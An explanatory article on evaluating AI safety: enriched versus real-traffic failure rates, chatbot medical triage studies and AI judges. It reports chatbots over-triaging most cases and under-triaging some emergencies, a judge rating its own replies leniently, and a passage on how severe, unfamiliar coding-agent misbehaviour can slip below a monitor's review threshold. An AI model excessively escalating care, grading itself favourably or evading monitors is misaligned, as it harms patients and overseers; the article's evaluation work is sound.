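| | August 2025 model | October 2025 model | Fall in failures on the difficult set | Estimated fall in failures in real traffic |
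|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

The third column is calculated from the first two. For psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% of the set to 8%. In two of the three areas, the improvement on the difficult set was clearly larger than the estimated improvement in real traffic. The choice of cases may be one reason. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the sets around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. A set chosen for one model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage against any other, including its successor. The clinic would make the same mistake if it compared a new AI with the old one only on emergencies the old one had missed.

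Human–human agreement also depends on which cases are selected. OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses in serious mental health situations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. They would presumably have agreed much more often in everyday chats, where most responses are obviously fine. Comparing an AI's agreement with clinicians in ordinary traffic against a human benchmark of 71% to 77% would therefore be misleading, because both rates have to come from the same set of items to be comparable.

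More recently, OpenAI has published both kinds of figure for GPT-5.5. The model failed to give a safe response to 17.8% of difficult prompts about harassment. On prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of the model's turns, or one in 1,800, would potentially violate the harassment policy. The first rate is about 300 times the second.

A model's score on difficult prompts and its compliance rate in ordinary traffic can move in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 scored higher on the difficult harassment prompts than its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking (82.2% against 79.0%). But in ordinary traffic, OpenAI had estimated a slightly lower violation rate for the predecessor, at 0.047% (99.9534% compliance). GPT-5.5 may not actually be worse in ordinary traffic, because the two estimates used traffic from different periods and OpenAI calls the method experimental.

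Difficult sets also contain more items with disputable labels. GPT-5.5 appeared to do worse than its predecessor on hateful content, scoring 86.8% against 94.3%. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score was caused by requests to translate hateful text, which don't violate its policies.

### How raters change when severe cases are common

Reweighting assumes that a rater makes the same errors on the enriched set as in ordinary work. This may not hold, because people who rarely find anything tend to search less thoroughly and need stronger evidence before flagging a case. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

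Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect among breast cancer specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Six of the 14 radiologists later read just those 100 mammograms in a single session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, though that difference could be due to chance.

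Unlike in the clinic, the radiologists also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. Other experiments avoided the problem by changing only what radiologists expected. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two experiments in which radiologists each read 30 chest X-rays, of which 15 were always abnormal. Those who expected nine abnormal images averaged 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image, while those who expected 22 averaged 17 to 18 seconds.

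Longer searches don't always find more. In *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016) showed 13 trainee radiologists the same ten videos of the inside of the colon three times, each time stating a different prevalence of abnormalities. The trainees found 71% of the polyps when told the prevalence was 20%, 86% when told 50% and 75% when told 80%. The researchers conclude that expected prevalence had no large effect overall. However, even 20% is far higher than the prevalence of cancer in screening.

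Their test also had only five videos with polyps, and almost every trainee found the polyp in three of them, so only two videos could show much difference. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* also reported a negative result, finding no increase in misses when targets were rare, and suggests that the task may have been too easy.

By contrast, nine experienced radiologists in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) reread mammograms from their own clinical work as part of an enriched set. On average, they performed worse than they had in the clinic and differed more from each other.

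An enriched set may therefore make people look better than they are, and an evaluator should allow for that possibility. If the second clinician's miss rate rose in daily work by the same factor as in Evans and colleagues' study, it would go from 5% to 12.5%. That is still far below the AI's 40%. But if the AI missed only 10%, the adjustment would mean that the clinician missed more emergencies than the AI, not fewer.

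A more direct solution is to plant known cases in people's normal work, as Evans and colleagues suggest doing for routine audits. If the clinic planted 50 old emergencies, with names and dates changed, among every 10,000 messages, emergencies would rise only from 1% to about 1.5% of messages. Planting 200 would take 40,000 messages. The clinic would also have to cancel the alarm for each planted message before anyone called an ambulance.

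Planting many more cases would defeat the purpose of the audit because it would change how people work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an attempt to make people search harder by adding fake targets to a simulated screening task. They found more targets, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled, to a level the researchers considered too high for real screening.

An AI that judges each message separately has no information about how common emergencies are among the others. But organisations often put many items into one prompt to save money, and the other items can then influence each verdict. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small language models judge the same items in different random batches of 25. For potentially harmful comments and students' short answers, moving items to new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions but hardly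 changed a standard measure of accuracy against human labels. One model, Gemma-4, flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time but only 31% in batches.

Most of that variation came from the order and position of the items, not from which items shared the batch. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested the effect of the mix more directly, by varying the share of harmful sentences in a long prompt from 5% to 50%. When that share was higher, the models found a larger proportion of the harmful sentences and were more inclined to call sentences harmful.

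Suppose the clinic's AI reads 25 messages at a time. In ordinary use, 78% of its batches would contain no emergency, while random batches from the enriched set would contain ten emergencies on average. The clinic could avoid this mismatch by giving the AI one message per prompt, both in the test and in use. Xie and Alanwar recommend one item per prompt when items are ambiguous. If the clinic keeps using batches, it should place each test emergency in its own batch with 24 routine messages.

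### Reviewing only what the AI flags

Once an AI is in use, staff check the messages it flags because they have to deal with those anyway. At the clinic, they would read 420 messages and find 60 emergencies and 360 false alarms. They might conclude that the AI flagged too many messages and make it less sensitive. The 40 emergencies it missed would be among the 9,580 messages nobody checked. If the clinic built a test set from the emergencies it knew about, the AI would score 100%, because it had already flagged all of them.

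The clinic therefore has to read some unflagged messages too, but it won't learn much from a small random sample. Only one in 240 unflagged messages is an emergency, so a sample of 500 would contain about two, and 12% of such samples would contain none. By the rule of three, finding no emergencies in a sample of 500 shows only that they make up fewer than 0.6% of unflagged messages. The AI could still have missed 57 emergencies, almost as many as it caught.

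A second rater makes the search more efficient. If the clinician's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the clinician would flag about 38 of the 40 emergencies that the AI missed, along with about 573 routine messages that the AI correctly did not flag. The panel could then find those 38 emergencies by reading 611 messages. In practice, both raters would probably overlook some of the same vaguely worded messages, so the panel should also read a random sample of the messages that neither flagged.

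OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents shows why the unflagged items matter. The monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and OpenAI says that people mainly review transcripts graded 3 or 4. To estimate how well the monitor would detect unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed each known category in turn from the monitor's instructions and had it regrade that category's examples. Of the transcripts normally graded 3, 95% still got at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. Most cases of severe but unfamiliar misbehaviour could therefore fall just below the grades that people usually review. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to bring unusual transcripts graded 1 or 2 to people's attention.

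## Splitting agreement by severity in medical triage

Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care. It is a good task for comparing overall agreement with agreement on severe cases, because its labels already form a scale of urgency and its two kinds of error differ greatly in the harm they cause. *Under-triage*, a miss, is advising less urgent care than the patient needs, which can lead to death. *Over-triage*, a false alarm, is advising more urgent care than the patient needs, which usually leads to an unnecessary visit.

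### A high kappa with missed emergencies

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. Two thirds of the questions came from public patient enquiries, and experts wrote the rest. A panel had already rated each question's urgency from 1 (emergency care immediately) to 5 (monitoring at home). The researchers set quotas of 50 low-risk, 50 moderate-risk and 50 high-risk questions, and every high-risk question was at level 1. Two respiratory physicians then recorded the urgency level each response recommended, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

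| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, all 150 questions | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Acceptable triage level, all 150 | 88.7% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Acceptable triage level, 50 high-risk questions | 84% | 72% | 62% |
| High-risk questions under-triaged | 4 (8%) | 8 (16%) | 11 (22%) |
| 95% interval for that rate | 2% to 19% | 7% to 29% | 12% to 36% |

The intervals in the last row are exact binomial calculations from the published counts. ChatGPT-5.5's under-triage rate could be as low as one emergency in 50 or as high as nearly one in five. An evaluator would need about 310 high-risk questions to reduce the margin of error for that rate to 3 percentage points. The ranking of the three chatbots is somewhat firmer than the intervals suggest, because all three answered the same questions. Xiao and colleagues report a P value of 0.035 for the difference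 in high-risk under-triage.

A weighted kappa of 0.92 is compatible with missing one emergency in 12, and a chatbot could miss far more and still score about as high. One example would be a chatbot that recommended same-day care (level 2) for all 50 high-risk questions and got the other 100 exactly right, with those 100 spread evenly over levels 2 to 5. Under quadratic weights, its average disagreement would be 50/150, or 0.33, compared with 3.67 expected by chance, so its weighted kappa would be 1 − 0.33 / 3.67, or 0.91. That would put it between ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although it under-triaged every emergency. Its score would be high because each error is only one level off, while chance produces much larger disagreements on a test set that covers all five levels. Linear weights would give it 0.79. The paper doesn't say which weights it used.

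An evaluator who splits results by severity has to use plain rates, because kappa doesn't work on the high-risk questions alone. Those questions all have the same reference label, so the disagreement expected by chance equals the disagreement observed. Kappa is therefore zero whether the chatbot catches few of the emergencies or most of them, and undefined if it catches them all.

Two physicians rated how urgent each chatbot's advice was. Their ratings of triage level had a weighted kappa of 0.89, slightly below ChatGPT-5.5's 0.92. The physicians' kappa is not a human benchmark for triage. They did not triage the patients themselves, so it doesn't show how many of the 50 emergencies a doctor would have missed.

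The reported high-risk results also don't sum to 50. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable level on 42 of the 50 questions and under-triaged four, which leaves four more. It can't have over-triaged them, because level 1 is the most urgent, and it failed to give a clear recommendation on only two questions in the whole test. At least two responses are therefore unexplained, and the other two chatbots' results have similar gaps. It is more cautious to count every high-risk response without an acceptable triage level as a failure, which gives failure rates of 16%, 28% and 38%. This measure also better reflects what patients need, since someone with a collapsed lung must be told to go to hospital, and some answers may never mention when to seek care.

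The equal quotas make the overall figures more sensitive to errors on emergencies than they would be in ordinary use. On the 100 low-risk and moderate-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable level 91% of the time. If only one question in 100 were high-risk, its overall rate would be 90.9%, and getting every high-risk question wrong would lower that only to 90.1%.

Xiao and colleagues asked each question again about ten days later, in a new conversation. ChatGPT-5.5's two answers were clinically consistent for 94% of questions and Grok 4.1's for 85%. For eight of the 150 questions, Grok 4.1's two recommendations differed by at least two levels of urgency or switched between emergency care and home or routine care. Consistency alone is weak evidence of safety, because a chatbot that gives the same dangerous advice twice counts as consistent.

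### ChatGPT Health's errors at both ends of the scale

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each case came in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to a doctor, for a total of 960 responses. ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5 mini, a small model that is now old.

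Three physicians set the reference labels. For half of the cases, they accepted only one level of urgency, and 480 responses came from these clear cases.

| Correct level | Cases | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |
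| All clear cases | 30 | 480 | 66% |

The overall accuracy of 66% combines the four rows above it but describes none of them well, and the emergencies have little effect on it. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergency responses, each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. If it had sent all 33 patients to the emergency department, its overall accuracy would have risen only to 73%.

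Most of its other errors were much less dangerous. In 83 of the 128 responses about patients who could have stayed at home, it recommended more care than they needed, mostly a scheduled appointment. It never sent any of these patients to an emergency department.

In the other 480 responses, the physicians had accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Only three responses fell below the lower one, but when both "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department" were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. Scoring both as correct hides that tendency, which would matter if some of those patients were sicker than they appeared. In these borderline cases, a comment from a friend or relative also raised the rate of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

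### The missing crisis banner

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a failure that the triage scores could not show. ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which are irrelevant to suicide risk.

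In all 32 responses, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The physicians had accepted either that or the emergency department as correct, so its triage score for him was perfect.

The researchers then added five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts, for a total of seven, and presented each with and without test results. The banner appeared for only four of these 14 cases, and never in the 160 responses to the other ten. In three scenarios, the patient had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, but the banner appeared for only one of those six cases. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about how he would do it.

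Seven scenarios are too few to establish how often the banner fails in real use, and ChatGPT Health could still urge the patient to get help in its text when the banner doesn't appear. But a difference between 16 out of 16 and 0 out of 16 is unlikely to be due to chance. To find such failures, evaluators have to score each safeguard separately, because measures of agreement on urgency don't include safeguards.

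### Testing the 52% headline

The finding that attracted the most attention was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, but it rests on only two patients. One was having an asthma attack, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each appeared with and without test results, so there were four emergency cases. The researchers separately tested four textbook emergencies, also with and without results.

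| Emergency | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 128 |

Pooling all six emergencies gives 33 errors out of 192, or 17%, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. That figure is no more authoritative than 52%, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers happened to include. If they had added four more illnesses that resemble this asthma attack, the pooled rate might have gone up instead of down.

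The 64 responses also cover only two patients, each in 32 versions, so they are not independent cases and provide little evidence about other kinds of emergency.

The asthma label is disputed. The patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and in the version with test results his blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. ChatGPT Health noted that this was an early sign of breathing trouble, then played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay such a patient's care. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a physician who took part in a re-test disagreed that the patient clearly needed an emergency department.

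Three physicians who agreed closely and based their labels on guidelines deserve more weight than one who disagreed. Still, almost the whole result depends on the label for the asthma case. Without that case, ChatGPT Health under-triaged five of 160 emergency responses, or 3%. The under-triage rate is therefore 52%, 17% or 3%, depending on which emergencies are included.

Even so, ChatGPT Health nearly always told this particular asthma patient to wait, even when it had mentioned the warning sign, yet it recognised every stroke. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but struggles when the danger lies in how an illness is progressing. Two scenarios are too few to confirm that, but an evaluator could test it by collecting several dozen different emergencies in which the danger lies in the progression and scoring them as a separate group.

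### How the format of the answer changes the result

OpenAI objected to the test on different grounds. According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is meant for continuing conversations, in which users add details and ask more questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had sent a single message and required the chatbot to pick a letter from A to D without asking any questions first. They acknowledge that a forced choice rules out the hedged advice a chatbot would normally give, but argue that real users would probably fare worse, since people leave out symptoms and misapply good advice.

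Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format matters by running the plain version of each of the 60 cases through six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four formats. In two of the formats, the models answered in their own words and two AI judges converted each answer to a letter.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
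|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Overall accuracy stayed within six points, while emergency under-triage tripled between the first row and the last. Only four of the 60 cases were clear emergencies, so a 33-point change in their under-triage rate can move overall accuracy by only about two points. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy while changing the format would have seen almost no change.

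The judges gave every free-text answer that counted as under-triage a C, meaning the patient should see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level between "now" and "24–48 hours", so the judges counted "today" as "24–48 hours". The under-triage results therefore don't show that the models became three times as dangerous. Xiao and colleagues' five-level scale has a separate level for same-day care, which would have avoided some of this problem.

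The format may have changed the advice as well as the scoring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the experiment can't separate the two effects because the models wrote a new answer for each format. In an earlier experiment of theirs, which used asthma and other cases written by AI models under a physician's direction, the results pointed in the opposite direction. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose a letter for the asthma case, it chose the emergency department in none of 25 trials, but its free-text answers recommended emergency care in all 25. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in four of 25 trials when it had to pick a letter and recommended it in all 25 free-text answers, while two Claude models got every trial right in both formats. An earlier version of the paper had blamed triage failures on the evaluation format rather than the models' ability, but the researchers narrowed that claim after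 the second experiment.

The re-test doesn't show that ChatGPT Health triages safely, because it tested other models and used only one of the 16 versions of each case. On those plain versions, ChatGPT Health's original answers were 80.0% accurate, about the same as the six models, and it under-triaged one of the four emergencies. The six models did badly in every format on the asthma case without test results. With the original prompt, only four of their 12 responses sent that patient to the emergency department.

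The free-text answers give some support to OpenAI's argument about conversations. By a rough keyword count, 60% of them made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked a question. None of these studies tested what happened next. A patient might measure her ketones and go straight to hospital, or she might read "be seen today" and wait until after work. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask its questions before its final advice is scored. The single-message results cover only a chatbot's first reply, though some patients will end the conversation there.

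The right test format depends on how people will use the system. The invented clinic's AI only sorts messages into two piles, so a test that forces it to choose a label matches its job. A chatbot that writes advice to patients should also write advice in the test, and graders should be able to record "today" and "tomorrow" as different answers.

### Low accuracy with few missed emergencies

Overall accuracy can also make a system look worse at emergencies than it is. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric cases, divided equally among four levels of urgency. Accuracy averaged 53% and ranged from 42% to 72% across chatbots. Yet only 23 of the 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%) under-triaged the case. Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 763 were over-triage.

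Fifty clinicians rated the same cases, and pairs of them agreed 63% of the time. An organisation that required chatbots to match that rate would reject many of them for being too cautious, even though they caught about 94% of emergencies.

The chatbots did better than a rule that marks every case as an emergency, but they over-triaged 80% of the patients who needed an assessment within a week. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most. The problem seems to be mainly where each chatbot sets the cutoffs between urgency levels, since most of them ranked the cases by urgency about equally well. When the researchers adjusted each chatbot's labels with a fixed rule, accuracy improved without the chatbots missing any more emergencies. They confirmed this on new messages, though these described the same 112 cases.

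The 5.5% also has a wide 95% interval, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the 415 responses concern only 28 different emergencies. One AI model wrote the cases and another turned them into messages, each meant to contain all the facts needed for triage. When Weilnhammer and colleagues counted only the cases that at least 75% of clinicians had called emergencies, under-triage rose to 8.1%. The missed cases resembled ChatGPT Health's mistakes with asthma. Chatbots often identified severe deterioration but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because a standard sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent.

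Changing the response format mattered less here. When the chatbots gave a one-sentence recommendation without seeing the four levels, they still caught 96% of emergencies, so it is unsafe to assume that either free text or a forced choice always raises under-triage.

Comparing this study with the one on ChatGPT Health shows how a ranking by accuracy could mislead. ChatGPT Health was right on 66% of clear cases and 48% of emergencies, while the 15 chatbots averaged 53% and 94%. The studies used different patients, so we can't tell from these figures which system is safer.

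### Comparing AI with nurses and doctors

Before deciding whether an AI misses too many emergencies, an evaluator needs to know how many human clinicians miss, but comparisons often report only an average. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. It gives no separate figure for the diagnoses emergency doctors worry most about missing, such as sepsis in a patient who seems to have flu. By the formula for the lowest possible agreement on severe cases, the model could have missed all of these if they made up no more than 33% of cases, and the physicians could have missed all of them if the share was no more than 45%. Neither worst case is likely, but the averages don't rule out that the model missed more of them than the physicians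 did. Counting nearly correct diagnoses as successes is also a problem, because a near miss that might be harmless for a rash could be fatal for a blood clot.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) reports severe cases separately. The study compared nurses and two AI models, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3, with specialist physicians on 1,505 children at an Istanbul emergency department in spring 2025. Both models were current then but are now old. The nurses, models and physicians all used the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. The physicians placed no child at level 1, so the critical patients were the 129 at level 2.

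| | Nurses | ChatGPT 4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with physicians, all 1,505 children | 53.1% | 76.1% | 47.0% |
| Critical children recognised (of 129) | 48 (37.2%) | 107 (82.9%) | 126 (97.7%) |
| Critical children missed | 81 | 22 | 3 |
| Other children marked critical | 1 | 27 | 213 |

Grok 3 had the lowest overall agreement and missed the fewest critical children. If the hospital had required an AI to agree with physicians as often as its nurses did, Grok 3 would have failed. The nurses missed 81 of the 129 critical children and placed 19 of those 81 children two levels too low, so another AI could have passed while missing just as many.

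The break-even ratio from the message example helps to compare the three. ChatGPT 4o missed 59 fewer critical children than the nurses and wrongly marked 26 more as critical, so it was the better rater unless a miss was less than half as bad as a false alarm, which hardly anyone would claim. Grok 3 missed 19 fewer than ChatGPT 4o but raised 186 more false alarms, so it was better only if a miss was more than about ten times as bad. Some hospitals would accept that, but in others, over 200 false emergencies a month would delay care for the children who were really ill.

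Several features of the study probably made the AI models look better than they would in practice. They received a written summary with vital signs, while the nurses were assessing children in a busy department. One physician set the reference label for each child, and nobody checked how consistently the physicians used the scale. Their labels do fit later outcomes, since 60 of the 129 critical children were admitted to hospital, compared with four of the other 1,376. The published table of nurses' errors and the full table of their verdicts disagree on the number of under-triaged children (519 in one and 411 in the other), but both give the same number of critical children recognised.

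The study also excluded children who arrived by ambulance or with injuries, which probably removed many of the sickest. It therefore can't show how nurses or AI models would handle a child who needs immediate treatment to survive. The nurses' 37% may not apply at other hospitals either, because it depended heavily on which children came in. They recognised 59% of critical children with a chronic illness but only 28% of those without one.

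## Using AI judges in place of human reviewers

A chatbot that misjudges an emergency endangers one patient, but an AI judge with the same weakness can approve every dangerous response of that kind, from every system it grades. Developers may use the judge's verdicts to calculate a published failure rate, decide whether to release a new version, or reward the next model during training. Software can check whether a sum is correct or a program works, and reward a model accordingly, but according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), no such check exists in open-ended fields such as medicine. Developers there have an AI judge score answers against a written rubric instead.

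### Lenient errors and strict errors

The usual evidence for an AI judge is its rate of agreement with human reviewers, like GPT-4's on MT-Bench. That rate doesn't show whether the judge's errors are mostly lenient or mostly strict. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) counted lenient and strict errors separately. The study took 50 medical conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench, deleted the second half of the user's last message in each, and had four models reply. A good reply would admit that information was missing, express uncertainty or ask a question, while a bad one would answer confidently as if the message were complete.

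The same four models then judged all the replies. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written each one or how the models had judged it. At least two of the three called 23 of the 50 overconfident.

| Judge | Lenient errors | Strict errors | Agreement with the majority | Overconfident replies caught (of 23) | Share of replies it calls overconfident |
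|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 1 | 66% | 7 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 3 | 62% | 7 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 3 | 70% | 11 | 28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 4 | 72% | 13 | 34% |

The last three columns are calculated from the published counts. By the majority's standard, 46% of the replies were overconfident. A developer who relied on GPT-5.5 would report 16%, about a third of that.

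Agreement alone could not have revealed this. A judge with one lenient error and 16 strict ones would also agree with the majority 66% of the time, but it would catch 22 of the 23 overconfident replies and report a rate of 76%. A judge with eight lenient errors and nine strict ones would have the same agreement rate and report an almost correct 48%, but it would miss eight overconfident replies. The agreement rate depends only on the total number of errors, so it can't show the difference between the number of strict and lenient errors, which determines how far off the reported rate is.

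Comparing the judges with human–human agreement would not have revealed the problem either. The two independent clinicians agreed on 37 of the 50 replies (74%). Grok 4.3 would have passed this comparison, since it agreed with the stricter clinician on 78% and with the more lenient one on 76%. Yet it approved nine of the 24 replies that the stricter clinician considered overconfident.

How lenient the judges look depends on which clinician is right. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other, with nine lenient errors and two strict ones. Afrasyab suggests that the clinicians may have been following two defensible policies, one of asking questions before giving any advice and the other of giving conditional advice while admitting what is unknown. An evaluator has to choose between such policies before anyone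 can say whether a judge is too lenient.

The test was also imperfect, because software had cut the messages automatically, often in the middle of a word, and 14 of the 33 different prompts behind the 50 replies could still be answered. Even so, the judges were more lenient still, relative to the majority, on the 28 replies for which Afrasyab considered the test valid. Afrasyab founded the company that funded the study and was one of the three raters, but the result for GPT-5.5 doesn't depend on Afrasyab's ratings. Measured against the stricter independent clinician alone, GPT-5.5 made 17 lenient errors and one strict one.

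GPT-5.5 also judged its own replies more favourably than the other three judges did. It called 14% of them overconfident, which ranked GPT-5.5 second among the four models. The other judges called an average of 30% overconfident, which ranked it third. Part of that gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. Adjusting for this left a difference of about ten percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

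Adding more judges only partly solved the problem. All four approved 31 of the 50 replies, and the stricter clinician rejected eight of those, compared with 17 lenient errors when GPT-5.5 judged alone. We should expect some errors to remain if the judges share a weakness, and there is earlier evidence that they do, since AI judges are poor at noticing what a text leaves out.

Judges can also be reliable about one kind of harm and unreliable about another. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess replies to two groups of questions. One group covered topics such as violence and crime, and the other involved automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. They translated each reply into five other languages and checked whether the verdicts stayed the same. On the regulated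 topics, Cohere's Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09. GPT-4o mini, which had written all the replies, gave matching verdicts 100% of the time, but its alpha could not be calculated, which happens only when a judge gives every reply the same label. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the same replies unsafe.

Nobody had labelled these replies by hand, so we can't tell which judge was most accurate. But a developer could have published very different safety figures for the same system depending on which judge it chose, and could have cited a consistency above 98% in support of some of them.

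### An ordering assistant's quality gate

An AI judge can detect a problem without anyone finding out. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate passes or fails each test conversation. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Software generated the customers' messages, with an emphasis on difficult situations, so real customers would probably run into fewer problems.

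An AI judge also read each conversation and scored whether the agent had understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised the service. It could add a note about any bug it suspected. Neither the scores nor the notes affected the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A conversation could therefore pass even if the judge scored it zero on everything.

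The judge's notes from a set of 220 conversations show what was lost:

- The judge suspected a bug in 125 of the conversations.
- In 114 of those notes, it described a problem with the contents of the cart or with the step in which the customer confirms the order.
- It filed 113 of those 114 under brand tone, because the rubric had no category for them.
- The gate failed none of the 220 conversations.

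One of the defects could have hurt someone. A customer asked what was in the cart, said they had just realised they were allergic to dairy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would have checked the cart for dairy first. The judge classified this case as a brand tone issue too, and the gate passed it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rubric and the wiring caused most of the missed defects. They are clearly right about the wiring, since no note from the judge could have changed the gate's decision. It is less clear how many of the 23 confirmed defects the judge detected, because they don't match its notes to them. They believe the judge does badly on problems it can detect only by comparing several turns of a conversation, such as an item that appears in the cart without being ordered. The "one in five" in their title comes from 31 of the same 100 conversations,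 in which they say the system captured two of nine recurring problems. The system presumably recorded those two in a separate log, because the gate failed no conversation in the batch.

Some of the notes were probably false alarms. Two people independently read a sample of 80 test conversations. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in nine (11%), while the judge flagged a possible bug in 57% of the 220 conversations. The two sets may not be directly comparable, and each reader missed problems that the other found. Still, a gate that failed every conversation with a note would probably block many good ones.

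The authors work at Lumivate and appear to have studied the company's own product. One analyst also did most of the review that found the 23 defects, so an outside check would be valuable. The exact number matters less than how the system failed, which the logs record without any human judgement.

An evaluator can separate these three failures by planting a known defect and following it through the system. If the judge's note doesn't mention the defect, the judge needs more information, such as the contents of the cart after each turn. If the note mentions it but no score changes, the rubric needs another category. If the score changes but the gate still passes the conversation, someone has to make the gate depend on that score.

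### Correcting a rate measured by an imperfect judge

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of error can estimate the true rate from the rate the judge reports. Epidemiologists do this for imperfect medical tests with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using the same formula for AI judges.

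Write π for the true share of cases and p for the share that the judge flags. The judge's *sensitivity*, Se, is the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity*, Sp, is the share of all other items it passes. The flagged items consist of true cases that the judge caught and other items that it flagged by mistake:

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

p = π × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

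and solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

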